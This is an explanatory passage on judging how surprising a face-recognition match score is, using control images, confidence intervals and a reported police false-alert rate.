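Running the same two crops through the same version of the system again should give the same score. If it doesn't, someone may have changed the crop, the settings or the software. The investigator can then compare the search image with pictures of people of the same sex and similar age and ancestry who are known to be unrelated to the person in it. Suppose the reported match scored 0.62, and 40 out of 10,000 of these control pictures score at least as high. In a gallery of 100,000 similar people, about 400 should then reach 0.62, so the match would not be surprising.

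If none of the 10,000 controls reaches 0.62, the match is more unusual, but perhaps not as unusual as it seems. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would allow about 30 such matches among 100,000 similar people. The investigator should also record how the match was found, including how many searches or pairs someone checked before noticing it.

If the records and controls confirm that one version of a system gives two unrelated people a score above its threshold, that single case refutes any claim that the system never confuses strangers. Dietterich's insect example similarly proves that a classifier can succeed by recognising bubbles.

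One case is very weak evidence of how often such matches happen, even when someone has counted the attempts. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports one incorrect alert in 383,356 match attempts by an English police force. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one in 15 million to one in 69,000. Even a range this wide cannot be calculated if somebody noticed the match by chance and nobody counted the comparisons.
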